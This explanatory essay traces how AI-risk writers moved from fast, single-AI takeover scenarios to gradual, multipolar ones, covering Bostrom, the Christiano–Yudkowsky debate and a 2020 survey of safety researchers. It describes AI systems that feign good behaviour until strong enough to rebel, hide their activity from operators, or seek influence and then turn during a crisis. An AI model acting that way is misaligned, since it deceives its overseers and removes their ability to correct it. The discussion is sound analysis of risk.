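# The Decline of Fast-Takeoff and Single-AI Takeover Scenarios After Large Language Models

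## The two kinds of takeover scenario and two explanations for the change

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence takes control of the world from humans. Writers on AI safety have described it with two main threat models, which are specific accounts of how AI would lead to catastrophe. In the older one, which dominated early writing on the subject, a single system passes human ability, improves itself within days or weeks and overpowers everyone before they can respond. In the gradual one, many AI systems spread through the economy over years and people slowly lose control of them. The gradual account became more prominent in the years around the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie ChatGPT and its successors. Self-improving AI returned to published scenarios from 2025 in a different form.

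The reason for the change in emphasis is unclear. People may have learned something about how AI develops. They may also have grown used to chatbots, which makes it harder to imagine a machine taking over the world in a week.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", lasts hours to months and comes with little warning. A gradual takeoff lasts years, and weaker AI changes the world before the most powerful systems arrive. Many authors call this a "slow takeoff", which can mislead newcomers because growth would still be faster than any in history.

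### The older scenario

The core idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

That argument does not specify how quickly this would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed a timescale in a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and local meant that the jump would happen inside one AI project while the rest of the economy carried on much as before. The resulting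 system would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. He thought this probably included molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might begin developing by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

Yudkowsky's mechanism was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with some algorithm, and its programmers ask it to find a better one. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and use it on the next problem. Humans who invented farming or science never rewrote their own neural circuitry. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. He also compared self-improvement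 to nuclear fission, where a tiny change can produce a very different result, because a chain reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average and grows if each releases 1.0006.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the scenario its standard vocabulary. Bostrom measured a takeoff from the point when a machine matches a typical human adult to the point when it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. He wrote of a fast takeoff that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

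He summed up the dynamics in a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom presented the formula as qualitative, because none of its three terms has agreed units, but it shows where the disagreement lies. If the AI supplies the design effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, and there is no explosion. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might well be low around the human level. He also expected design effort to surge after what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work contributes most of its further improvement. He concluded that a slow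 takeoff was improbable.

Speed matters in this scenario because it can produce a single winner. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He compared it to the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and might have been able to stop every other country from getting them. A project that used such a lead could become a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) had defined as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and a singleton could contain many independent agents with their own aims. In the takeover scenario, though, the singleton is an AI whose goals conflict with human survival or freedom.

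### The gradual scenario

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares the two scenarios. In the gradual one, AI transforms the economy before it becomes powerful enough to threaten anyone's survival, because whoever can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who became this view's best-known defender, stated it as a prediction about how quickly world output doubles.

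In a gradual takeoff, people would see the danger coming and could test systems somewhat below human level, and governments would have time to act. But nobody would be in charge, and the result would depend more on the usual muddled competition among companies and states than on any one laboratory's choices. In a sudden takeoff, researchers would need to have their safety methods ready without any trial and error, and the team with the first powerful AI would control everything that followed. The scenario a worried person expects therefore affects whether they should perfect the technical details beforehand or build the capacity to steer companies and governments.

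In the gradual scenario, AI can take over without a coup. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi (2023), a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, imagined an "ecosystem" of autonomous agents that depend on one another and on which human activity also depends. People could not predict its overall behaviour, and shutting it down would be as infeasible as shutting down the internet or the power grid. He distinguished this from a multipolar scenario, in which one AI could in principle dominate but treaties or rivalry prevent it. (In general usage, a multipolar world is any with several AIs or projects of comparable power, and a unipolar world has one dominant one.) Takahashi first presented the paper in Japanese in June 2018, so many-agent scenarios existed before large language model chatbots, which may have made them more popular.

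The labels have also shifted in meaning, so an author could move from the "fast" camp to the "slow" one without changing their forecast. This makes it easy to overstate how much opinion has changed. On 11 December 2008, ten days after his "weeks or hours" post, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Bostrom would have classed a two-year takeoff as moderate. The *AI Takeoff* reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, classifies a takeoff over years or decades as soft.

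### Four questions inside each scenario

Each scenario combines assumptions about how fast AI goes from human level to far beyond it, how continuous progress is, how many leading actors there are, and whether self-improvement drives progress. In the older scenario, the transition is very fast, progress is discontinuous and driven by self-improvement, and there is one leading actor. These assumptions don't have to go together, though people often treat them as a package.

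The speed of a takeoff is related to the number of leaders, as Bostrom showed using the gaps between states in technology races. For six strategic technologies, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently targeted warheads, the leader was ahead of the next country by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A takeoff of a few days would fit inside nearly any such gap, so it would almost certainly have one participant, while a takeoff of several decades would have many. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce one leader or several. In Bostrom's example of a fairly long takeoff with one winner, two projects each need twelve months to go from human level to superintelligence, including nine to reach the crossover, and the leader starts six months ahead. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover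 and can then disable it.

Conversely, a fast takeoff driven by self-improvement can have several participants. Suppose that four firms use similar methods on similar chips and hire one another's staff. One reaches human-level AI in January and the others follow within three weeks. All four systems then improve themselves, and the whole process takes four months. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that would keep competitors this close together, including leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. Whether the world stays multipolar afterwards depends on how much progress accelerates near the end, because with enough acceleration a three-week lead could still be decisive.

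Continuity is different from speed because it depends on what one measures. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable, although the rate of growth has not changed. Bostrom gave a more mechanical example, in which a program contains a specialised problem-solver and a general one. The general one improves steadily but contributes nothing while its answers are worse than the specialised one's. Once it overtakes, the whole program's performance starts to climb.

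Christiano accepted that AI would help to build better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth, but he argued that it did not imply a jump, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it. A jump could also happen without self-improvement. Bostrom suggested that if one missing insight had held back human-level AI for years, the system could leap from well below human ability to well above it as soon as programmers found it.

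An observation about one of the four therefore settles little about the others. Evidence that several companies are closely matched is relevant to the number of leaders, but it does not show whether progress will be quick. It is not enough reason to abandon the whole older scenario.

### Evidence and salience as explanations

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and its main users were researchers and software developers. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which brought an LLM to the general public. From 2025, companies sold agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with limited supervision.

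The first explanation is that people learned something about takeoff from large language models and the race to build them, and changed their views as a result. The second is that the change came from salience, which is how readily something comes to mind or holds attention, regardless of its probability. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. After 2022, the example of AI that came to mind most easily for most people was a program that politely answered questions, one user at a time.

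Salience could have favoured the older scenario too. In a 2008 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky supposed that Hanson saw the drama of the intelligence explosion as a main source of bias in its favour. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that people are instead biased against it, because it could come about by many different paths and people underestimate the likelihood of such outcomes. If a vivid story had inflated belief in sudden takeover, the later decline in that belief might be a correction, even if chatbots caused it.

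Testing either explanation requires separating credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, from the attention that person gives it. Bostrom thought activists had the most influence in scenarios where governments failed to notice what was coming, so he advised them to consider planning mostly for those, even if they believed governments would more probably take charge. Attention can also change while credence stays the same. A researcher might have put sudden takeover at 20 percent in 2016 and written about little else, then still put it at 20 percent in 2024 but written only about LLMs, because she could run experiments on them. If many researchers did the same, the number of published scenarios would fall sharply, but a survey of credences would show no change. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three when Alexander wrote.

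The two explanations imply different timing. Specialists could study GPT-3 from 2020, and ChatGPT, an easier-to-use relative, taught them comparatively little about how AI progresses. If evidence drove the change, much of the change among people who were paying attention should have come before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A sharp turn in the months after the release would look more like salience. But ChatGPT also set off a commercial race, which is real evidence about the number of leading actors, so a late change of mind about rivalry is easier to defend than one about speed.

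Evidence should have moved people who follow the technical results closely, including some who had defended the older scenario, while salience should have most affected people who first encountered the subject through a chatbot. The average opinion could also shift a long way without anyone changing their mind, because many people entered the field after 2022 and had never held the older view.

The reasons people give for changing their views are a further, weaker clue, since people often find reasons after the fact. Someone moved by evidence should be able to name an observation that the older scenario made unlikely. For example, Bostrom could not rule out that a lone hacker would be the first to build a self-improving AI, and the enormous cost of training leading models is evidence against that. Someone moved by salience is more likely to point out that current assistants seem harmless,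 or to leave out sudden takeover without giving a reason.

New evidence provides the hardest test of the two explanations. Bostrom distinguished the difficulty of reaching human level from the difficulty of going beyond it, and only the second determines how steep the takeoff is. Years of steady progress below human level are therefore a limited guide to what happens above it. A person who follows the evidence should have kept some credence in a steep takeoff, and should raise it if measurements show AI speeding up AI research or one developer pulling away from the rest. Agents make the two explanations hard to tell apart, because under either one we would expect agents to revive the older fears. They do some of the work of AI research, and they are also much easier to imagine as a threat than a chatbot. The explanations are easier to separate when measurement and publicity diverge, as with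 a dull technical report that contains important numbers, or a spectacular incident that adds nothing to what specialists knew about pace. If forecasts jumped after the incident but did not change after the report, that would be hard to explain by evidence.

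## Arguments against sudden takeover before ChatGPT

Robin Hanson made the best-known early case against a sudden takeover in the 2008 debate. He expected AI to transform the world as farming and industry had. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, Hanson thought many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would give other inventors something to build on. Mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Industrialisation happened gradually, and no single workshop ended up owning the result.

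Robin Hanson's argument against a sudden takeover depends on AI improving through many separate innovations that spread between projects. If making a machine smarter takes thousands of small inventions, a project that makes a few of them gains only a small lead and has to buy or copy the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought intelligence might have a compact core, in which case the project that found it would need little from the rest of the economy. When they debated the question in 2008, neither could point to an AI general enough to settle it.

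Hanson also thought the first human-level machines would be uploads (software copies of individual human brains), and wrote a book about how their economy would work. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which weakens that part of his account. But the growth argument doesn't depend on uploads, and it is the part later writers kept.

The weakness of extrapolating from smooth historical trends is that they are a good guide only while the inputs behind them stay roughly the same, and the same kind of human brain did all the work behind past economic growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times faster than ours and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Engineers had been doubling the density of transistors about every eighteen months. If that pace depends on how much thought goes into chips, the fast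 minds would need about 47 seconds for each doubling. In practice, as Alexander noted, factories and experiments would slow them down, but it would be strange if it still took eighteen months.

### Christiano's argument from slightly worse machines

Christiano took over the gradualist case in February 2018 with an essay titled *Takeoff Speeds*. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. His basic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

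1. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect on the world.
3. So before any AI can transform the world completely, weaker AI will already have transformed it a great deal.

The profit motive supports the first premise. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that amount would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the economy, though not take over the world. Its owner would have made enormous profits for those six months, so it would be odd if nobody had tried. The same reasoning applies to military power, since a rival could have spent less, earlier, to get nearly as large an advantage.

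Christiano turned the conclusion into a test based on world output. He predicted that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. World output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano's prediction would hold if growth rose to 20 percent for four years before reaching 100 percent, and fail if it went from 3 percent to 100 percent within a year. He guessed that AI able to raise growth to 100 percent would arrive years, rather than months or decades, after AI able to raise it to 50 percent.

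Christiano stressed that his "slow" takeoff meant AI would change the world sooner. Yudkowsky later objected that this is true only if both sides agree on when superintelligence arrives. He thought that, measured from the present, the slow view usually puts the large effects later.

The historical record supports the first premise well. Christiano thought nuclear weapons were the biggest exception, and he had not yet found an argument for treating AI like them that seemed to him nearly as strong as the physics of fission. The second premise is harder to defend. Many unfinished machines are useless, and whether a nearly finished AGI would be useful depends on how general intelligence works, which we can't learn directly from the history of other technologies.

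### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are close relatives, yet chimpanzees have almost no effect on the world and humans run it. If AI develops in the same way, the last version before AGI could be about as useful as a chimpanzee.

Alexander put a rough timescale on this, using a comparison he called very forced. If animal evolution began with the Cambrian period 500 million years ago, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are a little over 1 percent of it. The same share of the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

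Christiano replied that natural selection hadn't favoured chimpanzees for inventing technology or doing science. A simple change could therefore make them much better at both, and evolution had no reason to find it early. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does, sales rise suddenly, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful machines and would look for such a change from the start.

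He also argued that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is only limited evidence that intelligence has a hidden threshold. Even without a threshold, evolution might have produced such a gap because it was selecting for other things. If the chance of that was 50 percent, seeing the gap can at most double the odds that a threshold exists. If it was only 5 percent, seeing the gap could multiply the odds by up to 20. Yudkowsky answered that people should be suspicious of theories that explain away the few observations that contradict them. This amounts to saying that the chance is low, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

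Yudkowsky's main answer was that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be capable of building nuclear plants. He concluded that a small design change can open up many fields at once, whether or not anyone was aiming for it. Christiano could accept that such a change exists, but he thought AI developers would find it while their systems were still too weak to transform anything, and that the systems would then improve gradually. The two disagreed about how capable an AI will be in other respects when it becomes general, and evolution offers only one example to judge from.

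### Katja Grace's list of reasons for a jump

Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, began collecting arguments for sudden progress at the same time. Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the debate had been disappointing because so few people had changed their minds, and that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. Her list became AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which gives a reply to each argument and describes findings that would make the argument more convincing.

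AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure of progress well above its previous trend, and measured its size in years of progress at the previous rate. Computer chess ratings, for example, jumped by a little over five years of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years were rare on measures that people cared about, and the group had verified only about five. AGI would therefore need some special feature to make such a jump likely.

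A feedback loop was the most obvious reason to expect a sudden jump in AI progress. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the rarity of jumps in other technologies is little evidence against a loop in which each step is only slightly faster than the last. AI Impacts accepted that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, and that quantitative models showing very fast growth could make the argument for a sudden jump strong.

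Another argument was that intelligence might be simple enough to discover in one step. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. A third argument was that once developers had one AGI, they could quickly run a huge number of copies. But this is true of all software, and copying can enlarge an existing jump but doesn't create one on its own. For example, a new audio player can spread to millions of computers and make little difference, because each already had a slightly worse one.

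New inventions can also start out impressive. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first. AI Impacts thought this rarely happens with important inventions, because they usually improve something people could already do in another way. For example, if the first AGI revolutionised the economy, it would also cause a jump in the older measure of how well people can turn resources into profit.

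The list also included AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself several board games, as a possible recent jump. AI Impacts had not investigated this, but said that a confirmed jump on a measure researchers had been working to improve would raise its estimate for AGI.

People who cite Grace's review sometimes make her sound more confident than she was. She found none of the arguments very compelling. But she suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave a local takeoff a substantial probability. She thought a takeover could happen without any jump, though she considered it less likely.

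Those who expected a sudden takeover were slow to answer. A short LessWrong post in March 2018 collected first reactions from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares thought "discontinuity" was the wrong word for the dispute. He wanted to know whether improvement would come mainly from existing systems getting steadily better or from new systems that improved much faster as soon as they worked. Fourteen months after the two 2018 pieces, a LessWrong reader asked where the rebuttals were. MIRI staff replied that they still disagreed but had been short of time. As a result, the written debate from 2018 to 2021 made gradualism look more widely accepted than it was.

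### Arguments for AI risk without the jump

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described how newer arguments differed from the one Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. According to the paper, Bostrom's argument focused on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. It assumed a sudden jump in one system's abilities and concluded that an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity or its long-term prospects, was likely.

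Adamczewski showed that much of Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in AI capability. A single AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far ahead of every other AI. Designers lose the chance to learn by trial and error only if no slightly weaker system fails first. The "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, is less plausible without a jump, since weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught.

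Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the alignment problem. In their version, the gap that matters is between AI and humans, and no AI has to be far ahead of the rest. Other authors had moved further from Bostrom and worried about criminals or dictators misusing AI, wars between great powers, or competition gradually eroding human values. Adamczewski observed that people had worked out these newer arguments in less detail, and that it was often unclear which ones motivated people working on AI risk.

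His finding is good evidence of what people wrote, but weaker evidence of what they believed. One reader objected that many people who had worried about a jump had always thought it less likely than not, and had prepared for it because the consequences would be so bad. Another suggested that some of those who now worried about misuse had already done so in 2010, and that the AI safety community had since grown to include them.

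In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted both the older and newer arguments for AI risk. He called the older scenario the "brain in the box".

Garfinkel thought AI was more likely to take on a few more tasks each year, as it had with chess and then with recognising images. Systems would also become more general and more independent, and pursue goals over longer periods. By the time one of them could do everything a person can, it might already be far better than people at most tasks, and it would exist alongside many other very capable systems. People would have had some warning, which Garfinkel compared to climate change. Governments have handled climate change badly, but it would be much worse if the climate had changed overnight. Engineers would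 also have learned more about what could go wrong from less disastrous failures of less powerful systems.

He was almost as critical of the alternatives. Much of the newer case rested on a couple of recent blog posts, and he said he wouldn't feel comfortable recommending millions of dollars of spending on that basis alone, though he still supported more work on AI safety. But his own expectation of gradual progress extrapolated a trend among narrow systems, and that trend could change if someone found a simple route to generality.

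### Fast and discontinuous

The philosopher Will MacAskill had said that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. In 2020 Sammy Martin replied on LessWrong that the change was smaller than it looked. He thought people had become less confident in one claim, that progress would be discontinuous, but still accepted most of the others.

Martin defines progress as discontinuous if AI suddenly switches to a new pattern of growth, and as fast but continuous if a single pattern covers the whole period and accelerates very steeply. If AI research took 12 months to double its output, then 6, then 3, and so on, output would never jump, but infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Physical limits would stop this at some point. Alexander later made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, where he wrote that the face of Mount Everest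 is continuous and you still wouldn't want to ski down it.

Martin reads the old argument about self-improvement as showing that progress will be very fast once AI is better than humans at everything relevant, including AI research, but not how the world reaches that point. A discontinuity would require self-improvement to go abruptly from impossible to possible, so that an AI slightly below some level runs out of improvements while one slightly above it keeps finding more.

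Martin looked for the conditions that had produced jumps in other technologies. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some ways and better in others, and gunsmiths improved them over centuries. Powered flight arrived quickly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because the difference between a machine that can fly and one that can't is small. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly despite the enormous resources behind them, because a chain reaction needs many components to work together. AI is too valuable for people to neglect, so a discontinuity would need a threshold like the one in fission. Martin thought the existing arguments for such a threshold were hard to judge.

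Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an August 2019 LessWrong post that a continuous takeoff could still have one winner. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold while rivals copy one another no faster than today, a one-year lead would be worth about as much as a century's lead is now. But if copying also speeds up a hundredfold, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a century's lead is today. Copying would probably speed up, but by less than a hundredfold.

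### Takeover scenarios without a jump

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gave the gradual view its own account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. He wrote that catastrophe probably wouldn't involve one malicious system taking its creators by surprise, and described two other possibilities.

In the first scenario, machine learning is good at improving any number that people can track, but much less good at achieving what they care about when it is hard to measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes without reducing crime, and a company might use it to persuade its customers without helping them. As AI does more of the work, society increasingly pursues the measurable goals, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it towards anything else, without a battle or a single date on which they lose control.

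In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, because doing so often helps them perform well in training. These systems behave well as long as that gets them more influence. Eventually a war, natural disaster or other shock puts society under strain, and many automated systems fail or turn against people at about the same time. Humans may then be unable to recover control. A gradual takeoff can therefore still end in an abrupt takeover, after a build-up that takes years.

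The main objection to both stories was that people would notice the early failures and fix them. One reply was that early systems could be visibly misaligned but still useful enough for companies to keep. Another was that engineers might fix the visible symptoms but not the cause, which would make later failures harder to see. Neither reply showed that people would fail to fix the problems, and nobody had worked out the scenario in enough detail to say how likely that was.

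Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, put more of the blame on competition in his multipolar failure stories of March 2021. In one of them, companies automate their management and then the rest of their operations, because those that do so outcompete those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, become too fast and complicated for people to regulate, and eventually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. Critch called the mechanism a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry it out, so shutting down one company does little if a competitor takes its place.

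Christiano's stories require AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. In Critch's, the outcome could be fatal even if each system does roughly what its owner asks. Better alignment of individual systems might therefore prevent the catastrophes Christiano describes without preventing Critch's. Critch's account depends on nobody managing to regulate the competition over many years, which is a claim about politics as much as about AI. Researchers surveyed in 2020 gave each of Christiano's two stories about as much weight as the older scenario.

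### Yudkowsky's reply in 2021

Yudkowsky finally answered *Takeoff Speeds* at length on 14 September 2021, in a live commentary on a chat server, and then argued with Christiano for several hours. He began by rejecting Christiano's description of the fast view. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everybody, rather than growth leaping to thousands of percent a year.

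Yudkowsky thought output was a poor measure because laws and bureaucracies limit it. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses would face the same planning rules as human builders, but an AI trying to take over the world would not need anyone's permission. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips left plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely every country would block all of them. Yudkowsky's point still limits the four-year test, since output could fail to double either because AI is weak or because regulators have kept strong AI out of the economy.

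His central objection was to the second premise. Precursors nearly always exist, he said, but they often have almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was nearly self-sustaining but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower than the successful one. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

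These examples show that the premise can fail, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for that purpose, just as Christiano's side had chosen ships and chess programs. Alexander called this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis" and thought neither man entirely avoided it.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. Once a small improvement lets it hide everything, it can act. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects minor failures to provide a warning. The argument doesn't depend on a jump in intelligence, but it does require an AI that already has hostile goals and understands its situation.

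Yudkowsky again compared AI self-improvement to nuclear fission. Christiano replied that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier AI would have taken off first. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

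Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure the speed of AI research, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task takes, or how much revenue AI earns for a given investment.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had broken the trend in computer Go. But Christiano thought the field had sped up because a large laboratory had replaced individual programmers, and that nobody could speed up progress this way in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He named conditions that would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view, including total spending on AI research jumping from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, and people holding back from using AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly becoming willing. In the second case, he thought a hard takeoff was very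 likely.

Yudkowsky's predictions were harder to test than Christiano's. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, Christiano thought it would quickly reach revenue of something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano objected that a view that allows both outcomes shouldn't get credit when either happens. Yudkowsky's more confident claims were about what happens after AI becomes very powerful, when it would be too late to settle a bet.

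### Economics, history and language models

Arguments against a sudden takeover made almost no use of language models until 2021. Christiano's essay and Grace's review for AI Impacts came out in February 2018, a few months before OpenAI's first GPT model. Christiano argued from economics and technology in general, and Grace took her AI examples from chess, AlphaZero and self-driving cars. Martin's examples were guns, aircraft and bombs. In an interview published weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Garfinkel talked about chess, image recognition and fake videos.

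Adamczewski described the change among specialists more than three years before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started it. A new discovery is also an unlikely cause, because economic history and most of the facts about chimpanzees were as available in 2008 as in 2018. The timing may have more to do with who was writing, since the field had grown and Christiano worked on machine learning.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made self-improvement less central to the older scenario. Yudkowsky had introduced the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that starts a cycle of self-improvement. In 2017 he said he would talk more generally about how quickly an AI gains ability, because Go programs had improved impressively fast without rewriting themselves. Martin gave a similar reason why people discussed recursive self-improvement less than before. So some people talked less about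 self-improvement because they thought AI might advance quickly without it, which is not a reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

It was also unclear whether scaling up neural networks would cause a sudden jump in AI progress. In its review, AI Impacts listed among the possible reasons for a jump the idea that deep learning might already be the simple algorithm behind intelligence and only need more hardware. However, it noted that one would ordinarily expect adding hardware to produce continuous progress.

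When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed language models in 2021, each thought the models supported his side. Yudkowsky said that many abilities had seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that Hanson's view had not allowed for a program as general as GPT-3. Christiano said that the models improved continuously as they grew, and that the first demonstrations were almost useless. Both descriptions could be true, because Yudkowsky was describing the range of things the models could do and Christiano was describing how useful they were in practice.

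## What researchers said they believed

Most people who worked on AI risk never published an argument about takeoff, so the essays of 2018 to 2021 are a poor guide to how common each view was. A few surveys and interview studies reached some of these people.

### The 2020 survey of safety researchers

In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance at organisations including MIRI, AI Impacts and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five answered.

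The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. It listed the older scenario, takeover by a single AI, as "Superintelligence". The alternatives were Christiano's two scenarios, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other".

The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other." So by 2020 safety researchers as a group gave the older scenario about the same weight as each of the other four.

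Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one person gave an estimate of 70 percent or more. The middle half of the estimates for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 percent. Respondents also rated their confidence from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die), and the median rating was 2.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a summary, but Alexander described some of the other results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on Astral Codex Ten. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent. Multiplying that by the median for "Superintelligence" gives roughly a 1 percent chance of sudden takeover by one system. This estimate is crude because medians don't multiply exactly, but it suggests that many people in the field already saw the older scenario as a small part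 of the risk.

Alexander also noticed that people worried slightly more about scenarios close to their own work. Those in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave more to AI that pursues the wrong goals. The difference was about 10 versus 15 percent. People may choose jobs that match their worries, or working on a scenario may make it easier to imagine.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, a change ChatGPT can't have caused. This is the most direct evidence that individual researchers changed their minds, rather than being outnumbered by newcomers with different views.

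The survey is weaker evidence about takeoff speed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that respondents might have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. For example, a researcher in 2014 might have given AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance, with 16 points for sudden takeover and 4 for everything else. If she then read Christiano and by 2020 had added 16 points for gradual failures, she would still give sudden takeover 16 points, but its share of the total would have fallen from 80 percent to 44. The scenario also combined several assumptions, so someone who doubted only that there would be a single winner would have lowered their estimate too.

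The 69 percent figure also depends on memory. Respondents were comparing their current estimate with one from years earlier, which few of them are likely to have written down. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make the figure too low. But respondents who knew that the field had moved away from Bostrom might have misremembered moving with it, which would make the figure too high.

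The survey's summary noted that nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Salience could therefore have affected researchers' views before there were any chatbots. A researcher who could picture one detailed story of AI catastrophe in 2012 could picture several by 2020. But a good argument for a new scenario is also a reason to believe in it, so these answers fit both explanations.

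### The intelligence-explosion question

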